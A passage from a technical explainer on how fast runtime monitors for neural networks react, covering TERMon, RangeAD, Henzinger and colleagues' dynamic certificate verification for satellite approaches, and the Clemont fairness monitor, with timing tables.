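The reaction can still be slow when each decision is fast. A damaged weight affects every later input until someone restores it, but it may not trigger a warning each time. TERMon therefore combines the results of several consecutive inputs before it reports lasting damage. At ten images per second, each additional image delays the report by 100 milliseconds, so the number of images affects the reaction time far more than the two clock cycles do.

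Range checks are fast in software too. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records the usual range of each neuron and counts how many neurons fall outside their ranges for a new input. It doesn't stop early, so it makes the same comparisons for every input. On 12 collections of tabular data, it scored a whole test set in about 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.7 for the fastest competing method. These times exclude running the network, which has to happen anyway.

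Hinkamp and colleagues used a server with a powerful graphics card, which can process many records together. We therefore can't infer from the time for a whole test set how long a single record takes when it arrives alone. A vehicle's monitor has to process each image as it arrives, since it can't wait for thousands to accumulate.

### Solving a hard problem between two observations

Some monitors solve a hard problem while the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents one for systems such as a satellite approaching another satellite. The monitor checks a safety certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system, here the satellite's relative position and velocity. B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Where B is exactly zero, the system's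 motion must not decrease it. If these conditions hold, the satellite can never reach an unsafe state.

In this case B is a trained ReLU network, so it may be wrong. Proving the conditions for all states in advance takes a lot of computation. If the required precision needs 100 grid points per dimension, a grid over all six dimensions has 100⁶ (a trillion) points, while a grid along one path needs about 100. The monitor therefore checks only the region the satellite could reach in the near future.

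At each step, the monitor uses the current state and the limits on the satellite's thrust to calculate this region. If the region contains no unsafe state, the step is finished. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe state in the region for a state where B is zero, and finds which neurons of B are on there. For all states with the same activation pattern, B is a weighted sum plus a constant, so checking the conditions means solving a set of linear inequalities.

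The monitor then moves on to the neighbouring patterns, which differ from this one in a single neuron, and from there to their neighbours. It skips patterns it has already checked and those that don't occur in the region ahead. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response, such as switching to a backup controller.

Each pattern is easy to check, but there may be many of them. The smallest network in the experiments has 16 hidden neurons and therefore at most 65,536 patterns, while the largest has 256 neurons and up to 2²⁵⁶.

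Henzinger and colleagues prove that this monitor is sound if each step finishes before the next observation. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time the system needs, such as the time it takes to stop a vehicle. The monitor checks the next 2ε + h from the current state. The calculation may take almost ε, and its result has to remain valid for another ε until the next result is ready, and still cover the h after that. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a warning time of 4 seconds, each step has to look 4.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds.

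The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that every step finishes in time. It also assumes that the calculated region contains everything the system could do. If a step takes longer than ε, the engineer can run several steps in parallel and look further ahead to make up for the delay, but this still requires a limit on how long a step can take.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on 323 simulated approaches, with one step every 0.1 seconds. The table compares the time needed to verify each certificate in full with the monitor's average time per step. The monitor found no violation in "clear" runs and at least one in "flagged" runs.

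| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Full verification | 4 seconds ahead: clear / flagged | 20 seconds ahead: clear / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Safe, after 50 s | 2.5 ms / none flagged | 4.1 ms / none flagged |
| 4 × 8 | Safe, after 253 s | 2.7 ms / none flagged | 8.2 ms / none flagged |
| 8 × 16 | No result after 2 hours | 2.8 ms / 6.2 ms | 4.0 ms / 7.8 ms |
| 16 × 16 | Unsafe, after 6 s | 3.1 ms / 6.5 ms | 4.4 ms / 8.9 ms |

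The average times are well below the 100 milliseconds available. Looking further ahead takes longer but reveals more violations. For the largest network, the monitor flagged 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

These are again averages, and Henzinger and colleagues report no maximum. The averages probably include many quick steps in which the region ahead contained no unsafe state. They acknowledge that the monitor may have to check many patterns when the system is close to the certificate's boundary, which can affect real-time performance. The slowest steps may therefore occur when the satellite is closest to danger, which is consistent with the higher averages for flagged runs.

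This monitor is more data-dependent than a BDD lookup, because the number of patterns it checks changes with the state of the system. Henzinger and colleagues still consider it practical for real-time safety monitoring, based on its average times. Judged the same way, the 1.7 milliseconds measured in 2019 would not rule out the Boolean monitor. The BDD lookup is easier to justify under the stricter standard of a proven worst case, since its number of steps has a small, known limit.

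### When the stored data keeps growing

Clemont, the monitor that looks for similar inputs with different outputs, has to check each new input against all earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues require the search to finish consistently before the next input arrives. The simplest version compares inputs one by one, so this deadline becomes harder to meet as the system runs. At ten inputs per second, a search that takes 1 millisecond after an hour would take 24 milliseconds after a day and would pass the 100-millisecond deadline after a little over four days.

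Clemont offers several ways to shorten the search. A k-d tree repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so the search can skip parts that are too far away. Sorting-based nearest neighbour search (SNN) gives each input a number, chosen so that close inputs always have close numbers. The program keeps the inputs sorted by this number and compares only those in the relevant range. The BDD version narrows the search to nearby cells of a grid. Under some distance measures, two inputs are close only if they are close in every dimension, so Clemont can also divide the dimensions among several processor threads.

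Gupta and colleagues report the following average times per input for k-d trees and an alternative. The first three rows are for decisions about people, and the rest are for images.

| Data | k-d tree | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 0.30 ms | 0.74 ms (BDD) |
| COMPAS criminal-justice records | 0.49 ms | 4.50 ms (BDD) |
| Adult census records | 1.21 ms | 5.38 ms (BDD) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.09 ms | 1.87 ms (k-d tree, 16 threads) |
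| CIFAR-100 | 32.04 ms | 9.73 ms (k-d tree, 16 threads) |
| ImageNet | 37.73 s | 0.62 s (k-d tree, 16 threads) |

Most of these times would be short enough for a camera that takes ten images per second, but the ImageNet time would be too long even with 16 threads. An ImageNet image has about 150,500 numbers, compared with about 3,100 for a CIFAR image. For a bank that decides on a few loans per minute, half a second per decision would be fast enough.

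The k-d tree and SNN versions can also have long delays even when the average time per input is low. Adding each input to the search structure immediately would take too much work, so Clemont keeps recent inputs in a separate list and rebuilds the structure at regular intervals. Gupta and colleagues give a formula for choosing the interval that minimises the average time per input. If an ordinary search takes 1 millisecond and a rebuild takes 500 milliseconds after every 1,000 inputs, the average is only 1.5 milliseconds, but a camera would deliver five more images during each rebuild. Gupta and colleagues leave handling inputs that arrive during a calculation to future work.

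An engineer could give Clemont a fixed limit by discarding old inputs, but the monitor would then miss any conflict between a new input and one it had discarded.
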